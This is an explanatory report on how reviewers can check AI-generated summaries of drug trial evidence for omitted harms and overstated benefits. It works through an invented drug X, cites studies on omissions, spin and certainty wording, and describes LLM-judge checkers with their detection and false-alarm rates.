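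In a separate task, the models had to find contradictions within the papers. Given a full paper, GPT-5 found one of the 13 contradictions that a person had identified, but it found 12 when given only the relevant passages and tables. A likely reason is that the models overlook details in long texts. The researchers instead blame limits on how much text the models can take in, but a single paper fits easily within those limits. Either way, a reviewer may get a more complete summary of harms by giving the model the safety tables on their own.

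AI summaries of patients' medical records also contain more omissions than false statements. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five false statements in 147 summaries, or about one omission for every three summaries. In their own test, clinicians reviewed 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro using a list of facts that might be missing. The summaries had an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions each, counting those confirmed by at least one of two clinicians. The two studies used different documents and definitions, but part of the gap is probably because people find more omissions when they have a list to work from.

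Short summaries of long documents seem especially prone to omissions. Bedi and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B summarize several kinds of documents and GPT-5 mark every important source sentence that the summary did not cover. GPT-5 marked 9% of the sentences in radiology reports, which Llama shortened by a factor of 1.6, and 44% of those in biomedical articles, which Llama shortened by a factor of 13. GPT-5 must have counted a lot as important, because a summary that short could not have held it all. Still, a one-page summary of a whole study report will leave very little room for harms, so it is safer to summarize them separately.

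None of these studies measured how often a model omits a harm from a summary of a drug trial, and hardly any others seem to have tried. *Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) checked AI summaries of 96 trials for six features, including sample size and primary outcome, but not for harms. Its later check for false statements in 30 newer summaries scored any feature the model left out as "not applicable", so omissions did not count against the model. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) scored 51 trial summaries for how well they represented risks, but the models had received only seven fields from each trial's registry entry, which did not include the table of adverse events. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 medical summarization studies, only one of which had analysed the risks to patients.

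*Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports* (Landman, Healey and colleagues, 2024) uses the material closest to what a regulator reviews. The team, at the drug company Pfizer, worked with models from the GPT-3.5 period and, according to Williams, measured the factual accuracy of the summaries against the source tables. This is a measure of precision, or how much of what a summary states is correct, so a summary could score high and still omit harms.

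The best available evidence on harms comes from surgery. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues, 2026) scored the abstracts of 651 surgical trials for completeness. The published abstracts, written by people, got an average of 37% of the possible points for harms. GPT-4o rewrote them from the full articles, following a checklist that included harms, and its versions got 80% to 84%. GPT-4o also did the scoring, which probably inflated its results, although its scores agreed moderately well with experts' scores on 20 abstracts. In an earlier study cited in the paper, abstracts that GPT wrote from full reports met far fewer reporting standards than the originals. The checklist therefore probably made much of the difference, which is a good reason to name harms in the instructions. The scores measure whether an abstract reported harms properly,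 but not whether it left out the most important one.

### Harms missing from the source

A summary can include every harm in a journal article and still be incomplete, because articles themselves leave out harms. Junqueira and colleagues cite evidence that more than half of the deaths and suicides in trials of psychiatric drugs did not appear in the published reports. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes a comparison of articles on trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute with the institute's own trial database. The articles under-reported mild events and reported severe ones inconsistently. The same paper cites a review of 133 trial reports in leading medical journals from 2006 and 2007. Of those reports, 27% gave no information on severe adverse events, and 48% gave none on patients who withdrew because of one.

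The problem persists in newer trials. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* rated eight trials, published between 2011 and 2023, against current standards for reporting harms. The median trial met half of the standards, and none met more than 64%.

For the company's own trial, the agency has the study report and patient-level data, so it depends much less on articles than other readers do. The problem is more serious for background literature, such as articles on the harms of older heart failure drugs, but the reviewer can compare those articles with the trials' registry entries. According to *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025), which describes a tool for searching both articles and the registry, the registry's adverse event record covers deaths, serious events by organ system, and other events above a stated threshold, such as 5%. The threshold does not apply to serious events, so an entry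 for drug X should include all three liver terms. If an article and the registry disagree, the reviewer should record both figures and check whether they cover the same patients and period.

Published systematic reviews are a convenient source for a summary, but their safety data often contain errors made in copying from the trials. Xu and colleagues could not reproduce 17% of the trial data in reviews of adverse events, and they found at least one such error in 171 of the 201 reviews. Because harms are rare, a small error can greatly change the result. If two of 50 patients died on a drug and one of 50 on placebo, the risk ratio is 2, but if a reviewer records the two deaths as one, the ratio falls to 1 and the sign of harm disappears. When Xu and colleagues corrected the data in 288 meta-analyses, the effect changed direction in ten and gained or lost statistical significance in 19.

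In 221 of the 1,762 trials with errors, the reviewers had found no mention of a harm and entered zero. An AI model can easily make the same mistake by writing that a trial "found no liver injuries" when the trial didn't report whether there were any. Anyone checking an AI summary should accept a zero only if the source explicitly reports that no cases occurred.

### CONSORT Harms as a checklist

Reviewers can use CONSORT Harms 2022 as their standard for a complete account of harms. It extends CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a set of guidelines on what a trial report should contain, by changing 13 items of the main checklist and adding three. The items below are the most useful for checking a summary.

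| Item | Question for the reviewer | Answer for drug X |
|---|---|---|
| 6a | Which harms did investigators plan to measure, how and when? | Serious liver injury, over one year |
| 6c (new) | How did they find harms they had not planned to measure? | For example, an open question at each visit |
| 12a | How did they group event terms, and did they decide this in advance? | Three liver terms, grouped in the analysis plan |
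| 16 | How many patients did they include in the count? | 2,000 in each group |
| 17a | What was the result in each group, and how precise is the estimate? | 12 and 3; risk ratio 4.0 (1.1 to 14) |
| 17a2 (new) | Which outcomes does the report omit, why, and where are the data? | None, or a list with reasons |
| 17b | Are there both absolute and relative effects? | 0.45 percentage points more; four times the risk |
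| 17c (new) | If nobody had the event, does the report give a zero? | For example, no liver transplants in either group |

A low number of adverse events can't be interpreted without the items on methods, which are easy to skip. Investigators who test every patient's liver each month will find injuries that they would miss if they waited for patients to complain. They can also miss events by looking at the wrong time. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial of heparin, a blood thinner, in which investigators looked for a dangerous reaction on days 1 to 5 after surgery, although the reaction usually develops between days 5 and 14. A summary that reported few cases in that trial would be accurate but would provide very little evidence of safety.

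The guideline is for people who write up trials, so a short summary will not meet every item. A reviewer can apply it first to the source, to see what information exists, and then to the summary. In *Reporting of the harms from randomized controlled trials for psoriasis*, two investigators turned it into a 20-item form and filled it in independently for each trial. An agency could do the same. The guideline doesn't list the harms to look for in a particular drug, so reviewers still need the list from the safety tables.

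### When the sources are individual safety reports

After approval, the sources are often reports about single patients from doctors, companies and patients. The reviewer can still list first and compare afterwards, but the list needs one row per case instead of one per harm. Each row should give the report number, the patient's age, the dates of the first dose and the event, the outcome, any other medicines the patient was taking, and whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug.

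These reports have no placebo group, and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug or how many injuries went unreported, so the reviewer can't calculate a risk. Agencies often compare proportions of reports instead. Suppose 12 of an agency's 400 reports on drug X (3%) describe a serious liver injury, compared with 1% of the reports on all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is 3, which would justify a closer look but does not mean that the drug triples the risk. If a model overlooks six of the 12 cases, the ratio falls to 1.5, below the cut-off of 2 that many analysts use.

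Duplicate reports can make a count too high. A doctor, a patient and the company may all report the same injury, in different words and with slightly different dates, and a model may count it three times. It may also treat two similar patients as one. The reviewer should ask for the report numbers behind every count and check that each report in the source set appears exactly once, either in a category or on a list of duplicates. If the categories and the list together contain only 380 of 400 reports, 20 are missing, perhaps because the retrieval software never passed them to the model.

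Details matter more in case reports than in a trial, where randomization balances the patients' other illnesses and medicines between the groups. If a 54-year-old woman had liver failure, drug X is a more likely cause if she took nothing else than if she had also taken an overdose of acetaminophen. One well-documented case with no other plausible cause can be enough to start an investigation, but a summary of 400 reports may include it only in a count. Someone should therefore read every report of a death or serious liver injury in full, along with a random sample of the reports that the model assigned to other categories, because any liver case it missed would be among them.

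## Checking whether benefits are overstated

A summary of drug X could cite real studies, copy every figure correctly and report the liver injuries, and still make the drug look better than it is. An overstated effect is a benefit described as larger, more certain or more widely applicable than the source supports. Overstatement usually comes from the choice of words, the order of the results or a missing detail, so the reviewer has to compare what each sentence implies with what the trial showed.

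### Six ways to overstate without a false number

The examples are invented. The primary outcome is the one that the investigators chose in advance as the main test of the drug.

| Fault | Example | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Relative effect without the absolute one | "Drug X cuts admissions by 20%" | What share of each group had the event? |
| Secondary or subgroup result put first | "Drug X cut admissions by a third in patients under 65" | Is the first result the primary outcome, in everyone randomized? |
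| Substitute measure presented as patient benefit | "Drug X improves heart health", based on a blood test | Did the trial show that patients felt better, functioned better or lived longer? |
| Association written as cause | "Taking every tablet halved the risk of admission" | Did randomization create the two groups? |
| Lost uncertainty | "Drug X prevents admissions" | Is the verb as cautious as the source, and does the summary give the interval? |
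| Results extended to patients who were not studied | "Drug X works in heart patients" | Would everyone whom this phrase describes have qualified for the trial? |

The subgroup claim can be true and still mislead. Suppose half the patients in each group were under 65, and 60 of them were hospitalized on drug X and 90 on placebo. Their risk ratio is 0.67, a reduction of a third. Among the older patients, the counts are 100 and 110, for a ratio of 0.91. Dividing the younger patients' ratio by the older patients' gives 0.73, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 1.10. The interval includes 1, so the drug may work equally well at any age, and the result for the whole trial is the better estimate for both age groups.

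Substitute measures, also called surrogates, are harder to judge because the FDA accepts some of them as grounds for approval. But a drug can improve a surrogate and still harm the patient. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also increased deaths. A summary should therefore name what the investigators measured and let the reviewer decide what that means for patients.

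Causal wording can be wrong even when a trial is randomized. Suppose 5% of the patients who took every tablet of drug X went into hospital, compared with 11% of those who missed some. Patients were not randomly assigned to these two groups. Sicker patients may miss more tablets, and they would have gone into hospital more often anyway.

Leaving out uncertainty can also make a drug look safer. In the invented trial, 30 patients died on drug X and 32 on placebo, and a summary might conclude that the drug does not affect survival. The risk ratio is 0.94, but its interval runs from 0.57 to 1.54, so the data fit anything from 43% fewer deaths to 54% more. The automated review system *meta-pipe* includes this error in its list of overclaims, along with treating a very small p-value as proof of a large effect and claiming that a drug is better than a treatment it wasn't compared with. Drug X's trial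 compared it only with placebo, so the trial can't show that it is better than existing drugs. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) provides six ready-made questions on certainty, including one on whether a summary presents a preliminary finding as an established fact.

### Checking one sentence

Suppose that the summary of drug X contains this sentence: "Drug X cuts admissions by 20% in heart patients." The figure is correct, so a check of the numbers will pass it. A version that stays within the evidence is longer:

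"In a one-year randomized trial, 8% of adults with heart failure who took drug X went into hospital at least once, compared with 10% of those on placebo (risk ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.98)."

The longer sentence lets the reader see the absolute difference and how close to zero the true effect may be. "At least once" matters because the trial counted patients, and some of them may have been admitted several times. The total number of admissions could have fallen by more or less than 20%, or not at all.

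The most serious fault is the phrase "heart patients", which includes people with mild heart disease, whose risk of admission might be only 2% a year. If the drug reduced their risk by the same 20%, it would fall to 1.6%, and doctors would have to treat 250 of them for a year to keep one out of hospital. If the drug also injured their livers as often as it did in the trial, an extra 0.45% of them would suffer a serious injury, while 0.4% fewer would go into hospital. The benefit may justify the risk for patients with heart failure but could easily fail to do so for this wider group.

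### How often models broaden a claim

For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals, and 600 were of full clinical articles. They called a conclusion generalized if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared each summary with its source.

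Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many summaries had one after a plain request for a summary and after an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may backfire in the same way as telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. A reviewer could instead ask for specifics, such as the past tense, the population and the number of events in each group. This seems likely to work better, though the study did not test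 it.

The paper's headline comparison is itself a relative effect that needs careful interpretation. It describes LLM summaries of full articles as nearly five times more likely to generalize than summaries experts had written for doctors. This figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in frequency when the outcome is common. For Llama 3.3 70B and abstracts, the paper gives 39 times, but the frequencies are 89% and 20%, a ratio of about four and a half. Nothing can be more than five times as frequent as something that happens in 20% of cases.

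The measure also depends more on grammar than on whether a claim is true. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as a generalization even if the evidence is strong enough to support it, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether it was. Some of their examples are clearly serious, though. One abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control in young people over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses, the period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the word "safe".

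### Do newer models still do it?

The smaller models of 2026 tend to make findings sound more certain when they rewrite them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed how certain it sounded in 38% to 64% of cases. Across the tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The group used GPT-5.4 mini to compare how certain the texts sounded. The model agreed with the average human rating better than a typical person did, but people agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact rates are uncertain.

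Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences sound more certain with one paraphrase and 40% with five. The company's model may rewrite a result, and the agency's model may then rewrite it again. Each version may look faithful to the one before, so the reviewer should compare the final wording with the study report.

Changing the temperature does not reliably prevent overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalized conclusion at temperature zero than at 0.7, but Belem and colleagues found that always picking the most probable token made the distortion worse. The two groups tested different models and measured different things, so both may be right. In the newer study, instructions to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

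One possible reason is that models rate general claims too highly. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated such claims higher than both laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred them for reporting science, while people disliked them for that purpose.

Models also have trouble choosing words for a given degree of certainty. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions and two lists of phrases, such as "very likely" or "somewhat uncertain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher numbers, especially when the models had to describe uncertainty. Supplying the exact statistics did not solve the problem. Most of the nine models were small, but the result is a good reason for the reviewer rather than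 the model to choose the wording.

A summary can also overstate a benefit by adding claims that its source doesn't support. In *Faithful by Design* (July 2026), Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize trials for doctors, patients and insurers. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six criteria: factual accuracy, coverage of outcomes, risks and safety, statistical integrity, unsupported claims, and selective reporting. Unsupported claims had the worst average score, 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29. At least 23 of the 51 summaries therefore received the lowest score for unsupported claims, although the models had been instructed not to add information.

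There was only one annotator, so it is impossible to tell how much the scores depend on that person's strictness. Because the models had seen only part of each trial's registry entry, even a correct remark about how a drug works would count as unsupported. The 1.55 therefore reflects much more than overstated benefits. Selective reporting, which is more closely related to overstated benefits, averaged 2.71. Williams takes this as a sign that the models tended to favor positive results, but a score so close to 3 is weak evidence for that.

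None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. Until someone tests those models, an agency should assume that the fault remains, particularly if its tool runs on a smaller model.

### When the source is already slanted

A model can also overstate a benefit by accurately repeating a source that overstates it. Researchers call reporting "spin" if it makes a treatment look better than the results justify, whether or not the writers intended it. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts, depending on the field, for trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

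*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts from heart trials whose primary result was not statistically significant. The results section focused on a statistically significant secondary outcome in 14% of the abstracts and on a subgroup in 11%. A later audit, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. The most common form was describing an unfavorable result with optimistic words such as "encouraging". *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that 21% of articles overextended their conclusions, either by applying them to other patients or settings or by claiming patient benefit based on a substitute measure.

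In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether spin affects models, using 30 cancer trial abstracts that contained spin and 30 versions that earlier researchers had rewritten without it. In one of the trials, the hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse was 0.92, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.14, so the trial did not show that the new drug was better than the old one. The original abstract called the new drug "at least as effective" and stressed that responses lasted longer, while the rewritten abstract concluded that the drug was not more effective.

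The group asked 22 models to rate how beneficial each treatment was on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, the models rated the slanted versions 3.38 points higher, compared with 0.71 points for doctors and researchers who had answered the same question in the earlier study. Some rewritten abstracts also contained extra results, such as death rates, so part of the difference may be a sensible response to new facts, but that can't explain why the models reacted more strongly than people who had read the same pairs.

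The slant carried over into plain-language summaries that the models wrote from the abstracts, at least as judged by three of the same 22 models. It is unclear whether the summaries made the slant stronger. Even models that were good at recognizing spin when asked were swayed by it otherwise. When the group told the models to look for spin before rating the benefit, the difference fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. The same instruction helped less in a second test with 150 abstracts from other specialties. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

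Working from the full article removes some of the slant. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of them, including a health care journal, the discussion section was the most cautious part. This evidence is limited because it comes from one model's ratings of a single publisher's journals. However, the tinnitus audit, done by people, also found that 13% of abstracts drew a stronger conclusion than the full text.

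The company's clinical overview is the document in a submission most likely to contain spin. For drug X, the reviewer should copy the primary outcome from the protocol, then have the model summarize the results tables of the study report. If the summary opens with a different outcome, the reviewer needs to find out why.

Software can help with this comparison when there are many trials. Ajdovec and colleagues combined three small open models to decide whether a reported outcome matched the planned one, and the combination was right for 90% of 2,496 pairs. But 79% of the pairs did not match, so a program that always answered "different" would have been right for 79%. The combined models found 79% of the true matches, and about a quarter of the matches they reported were false.

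### Evidence in the models' favor

AI summaries did fairly well in the most direct comparison with experts. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, ten specialists each wrote a summary on one question, and three AI systems answered the same questions. Each specialist then judged the four summaries for five other questions without knowing who had written them. The specialists preferred the expert's summary in 26 of 50 cases, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance.

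The best AI system, which used Anthropic's Sonnet, scored 9.12 out of 10 on correctness, almost the same as the experts' 9.14. On usefulness it scored 7.34 and the experts scored 8.14. That difference just missed statistical significance, but 50 ratings of each are too few to show that the two were equally useful. The specialists took off fewer points for misinterpreted literature in the experts' summaries than in any of the AI ones, but they did not score overstated benefits separately. The summaries date from early 2025, so newer models may match the experts.

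Other results are more favorable. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, the two stronger models left a lot out but distorted nothing. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026) covers a study in *Nature* of OpenScholar, a system built to summarize literature. Experts preferred its summaries to those of PhD students and postdocs. But readers may prefer a summary because it is clear and thorough, without noticing that it leaves out an interval or describes a broader population than the one studied.

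The headache paper also cites MedEvidence, a benchmark that tests whether models reach the same conclusions as systematic reviews. The models did worse than the human experts and were often overconfident. These studies suggest that a good model with the right documents can state findings faithfully but is less reliable at judging how much they prove.

### Matching the wording to a GRADE rating

Systematic reviewers have a standard method for judging how certain evidence is, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so one trial can provide strong evidence on hospital admissions and weak evidence on deaths. The group that maintains GRADE also recommends wording for each level of certainty.

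| Certainty | Confidence in the estimate | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to it | "Drug X reduces admissions" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but may differ substantially | "Drug X probably reduces admissions" |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially | "Drug X may reduce admissions" |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially | "The evidence is very uncertain" |

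Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. The rater lowers the rating for any of five reasons: flaws in the methods that may have biased the results, disagreement between studies, indirectness, imprecision, and signs that unfavorable studies remain unpublished. Indirectness means that the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those the decision is about. Large effects and a few other features can raise the rating of observational evidence.

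For drug X, the evidence on admissions starts with a rating of high. The interval for the effect runs from 3.8 to 0.2 percentage points fewer admissions. With the smallest effect in that interval, 2,000 people would have four fewer admissions and, if the estimate for the liver is right, nine more serious liver injuries. Because the balance of benefit and harm could change within the interval, it is reasonable to lower the rating to moderate for imprecision, and the summary should use "probably reduces". For heart patients without heart failure, the evidence is also indirect, so the rating falls to low and the strongest wording allowed is "may reduce".

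The liver result is based on only 15 events, so its rating might be low as well. The matching phrase is then "may increase serious liver injuries", and a hurried reader could take "may" as a reason to ignore the harm. GRADE rates how sure we are of an effect, and a possible fourfold increase in liver injuries matters even when the evidence is weak. The summary should always give the numbers next to the phrase.

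Drug reviewers do not normally use GRADE, which its developers designed for systematic reviews and treatment guidelines. But they can borrow the wording in four steps:

1. Rate the certainty for each important outcome from the study report, before reading the summary, and write down the reason for each downgrade.
2. Give the model the ratings and the exact phrase to use for each outcome.
3. Require the risk in each group, the interval and the population in the same sentence or the next one.
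4. Search the finished text for stronger words, such as "proves", "clearly" or "prevents", and then read every sentence about a benefit, because a plain "reduces" can also be too strong.

A person should still do the first step. Research on how well models judge risk of bias, meaning flaws in a trial's methods, gives some idea of how well they would do it. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared models' ratings with those in Cochrane systematic reviews. The overall ratings matched in 57.5% of cases for the effect of being assigned to a treatment and in 70% for the effect of adhering to it. The first figure is more relevant to an approval, which normally rests on comparing all participants according to the treatment they were assigned.

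Human reviewers also disagree about these ratings, so some of the mismatches may not be errors by the model. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that the model agreed with people on the overall rating more often than some pairs of people agree with each other, but less often than the best pairs, who reach about 80%. Both studies cover only one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating. Indirectness and imprecision may be harder for a model to judge because they depend on details of the decision, such as which patients the label will cover and how small a benefit would still justify the liver injuries. A model can help by listing possible reasons for a downgrade for the reviewer to accept or reject.

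## What automated checkers catch and miss

In all the checks so far, a person compares the summary with its sources, which is slow. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), doctors compared single facts with systematic reviews, taking an average of six minutes per fact. At that rate, checking the 400 claims about drug X would take 40 hours. Pointers to the right tables should shorten this a lot, but agencies will still want software to do part of the work. Most automated text checkers now rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades or checks text, often text written by another model.

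### From sentence to verdict

The usual checker works in four steps.

1. A model splits the summary into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "it" becomes "drug X".
2. Software finds the passage in the source set that bears on the claim, by following the summary's pointer or by retrieval.
3. A model reads the claim and the passage together and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
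4. The software passes every claim without a "supported" verdict to a person, along with the passage.

Suppose the summary of drug X contains this sentence: "Within a year, 8% of adults with heart failure taking drug X were hospitalized, compared with 10% of those taking placebo, and the drug did not raise the risk of serious liver injury."

| Step | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Within a year, 8% of adults with heart failure went into hospital on drug X and 10% on placebo | Drug X did not raise the risk of serious liver injury in adults with heart failure within a year |
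| Find the passage | Admissions table: 160 of 2,000 and 200 of 2,000 | Liver table: 12 of 2,000 and 3 of 2,000 |
| Decide | Supported | Contradicted |
| Flag | No | Yes, and a person opens the liver table |

The checker catches the false claim only if it finds the liver table. It might instead retrieve the table of common adverse events, which omits events below 1%. The correct verdict would then be "not addressed", but a model could take the missing row as evidence that there were no injuries. If the sentence had ended after "placebo", the checker would have had no claim about the liver to check.

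Splitting sentences into claims can also introduce errors. When doctors examined 469 claims that Jung and colleagues had extracted from 200 sentences, they found that 3.6% distorted the original sentence and 3.6% lacked information needed to interpret them. One claim turned a benefit reported in only some studies into a general association. Another mentioned a possible risk of lymphoma but omitted the hazard ratio and interval. *VetScore* (2026), on a checker for veterinary answers, reports mostly minor splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), on a checker for biomedical answers, seems too optimistic in treating this step as solved. According to *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026), researchers rarely audit it, although a summary's score can depend on how the software splits the text. The reviewer should therefore see the original sentence next to each claim.

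The judge's instructions also affect what it catches. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) gives instructions that treat certainty as part of the claim, so a claim that states a possibility as fact counts as contradicted. They also tell the judge not to use outside knowledge, so a claim the source doesn't mention is marked "not addressed", however plausible it is.

Even a perfect support check would pass some misleading claims. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) points out that a claim can obscure something important even when every cited document supports it. For example, the totals for serious adverse events in the drug X trial would pass, although they hide the liver injuries.

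### Why a checker needs two rates

Two rates describe how well a checker works:

detection rate = errors flagged / all errors

false alarm rate = correct items flagged / all correct items

Suppose a checker has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If 40 of the 400 claims about drug X are wrong, it flags 32 of them, along with 36 correct ones. The reviewer looks up 68 claims instead of 400 and misses eight errors. If only eight claims are wrong, the same checker flags about six of them and 39 correct ones, so the share of flags that are false alarms rises from about half to almost 90%.

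If a developer reports only a checker's detection rate or only its false-alarm rate, readers can't tell whether the checker is useful. Flagging all 400 claims would give a detection rate of 100% but save no time, and flagging none would raise no false alarms but catch no errors.

### The August 2026 study of LLM judges

Fox, Markham and colleagues tested LLM judges on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026). Software called an AI scribe now drafts many such notes from a recording. The team started with transcripts and complete notes, then made copies of the notes with one planted error each. The main test used 293 notes with a fact removed, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 complete notes.

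The team built eight judges from the same GPT model. They varied whether the judge checked only for support or also for completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. They then compared each judge's rating of a flawed note with its rating of the complete version. A judge that guessed would rate the flawed note lower 50% of the time. The eight judges rated it lower 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when content had been omitted.

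In practice, a checker has only one version of a summary. When judges scored notes one at a time, they flagged 1% to 8% of the notes with omissions and a similar share of the complete ones. Asking them whether a note was complete, yes or no, raised detection to about 40%, but with a false alarm rate of 32%. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not produce a usable detector.

These judges probably miss omissions because an omission leaves no claim to check. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The team tested two versions of this method.

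| | Separate steps | One long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Detection rate for critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| What the person receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

In the version with separate steps, the model lists the facts without seeing the note, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is missing. This works better than averaging the verdicts, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average.

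At these rates, a flag is informative, but the absence of one is almost no evidence that a note is complete. Suppose half of all notes lack a fact they should contain. If the checker with separate steps flags a note, the probability of an omission rises from 50% to 90% (0.246 / (0.246 + 0.027)). If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 44% (0.754 / (0.754 + 0.973)). People may not do much better. In another study with planted errors, physicians caught a quarter to a third of the omissions, though their task was different.

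Both versions almost always missed an omission when the fact was absent from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, one version flagged none and the other flagged four. The version with separate steps was also worse than the ordinary judges at detecting added content, because it checks whether the listed facts are present, and an invented statement doesn't change that. An agency would also need to check whether the source supports each statement in the summary.

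Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The best of the eight judges rated the flawed version lower 94% of the time when it contained false statements the team had inserted, but only 83% of the time on MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts with errors labeled by physicians. Part of the drop is probably because MEDEC provides no source to check the text against. MEDEC also contains no omissions, so it provides no test of the results on omissions.

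A test on 261 notes from commercial scribes does address omissions. The version with separate steps flagged 52% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22% of the notes that an earlier check had cleared. The long prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier check missed. After the team adjusted the long prompt's threshold for these notes, it detected 32% of those with a verified omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. An agency would also have to set the threshold on its own documents. *One note in three* (2026), the companion study that supplied the notes, concludes that finding omissions remains mainly a job for human reviewers.

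### OmitEHR

A checker can also learn which facts matter by training on summaries that people wrote. Lin and colleagues did this with OmitEHR, which produced the lists of possible omissions in their test on hospital summaries. They collected the records of 5,000 hospital stays, each with a clinician's summary, and had an LLM mark which sentences of the record the summary reflected. They then trained a smaller model on most of the records to predict these marks. For a new patient, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences that a clinician would most likely have included, and an LLM checks which of them the AI summary doesn't cover.

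The comparison pipeline had GPT-5-mini rate the importance of every sentence instead. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten flags from each system for 25 patients, without knowing which system had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of OmitEHR's flags as meaningful omissions, compared with 33.2% of the other pipeline's. Both clinicians confirmed 28.4% of OmitEHR's flags and 6.8% of the other pipeline's. OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary.

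The 56.4% is the share of OmitEHR's flags that were right, not the share of omissions it caught. Nobody counted the omissions it missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per patient. The clinicians may also have agreed too readily, since each flag came with an LLM-written explanation and the team included no deliberately wrong ones. This applies to both systems, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the percentages.

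### Trial reports and literature summaries

These results may not transfer to a study report of several thousand pages. Fox and colleagues had about 39 facts to check per consultation, while a study report contains many thousands, most of which a summary can leave out. Even with the short notes, the false alarm rate rose to 36% when the team also flagged missing facts of medium importance.

Ordinary software can copy every serious event and its counts from a study report's safety tables into a list, without relying on a model to select the important ones. The reviewer can add the outcomes and harms chosen before the summary was written. The judge then only has to check whether the summary reports each item with the right numbers. This is probably the most useful way for an agency to apply the August study.

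OmitEHR would need thousands of past summaries with their sources. The FDA has decades of written reviews and could try to train such a model on them. But the model would learn what earlier reviewers thought worth including, so it might rank a harm low if it was unlike any they had seen.

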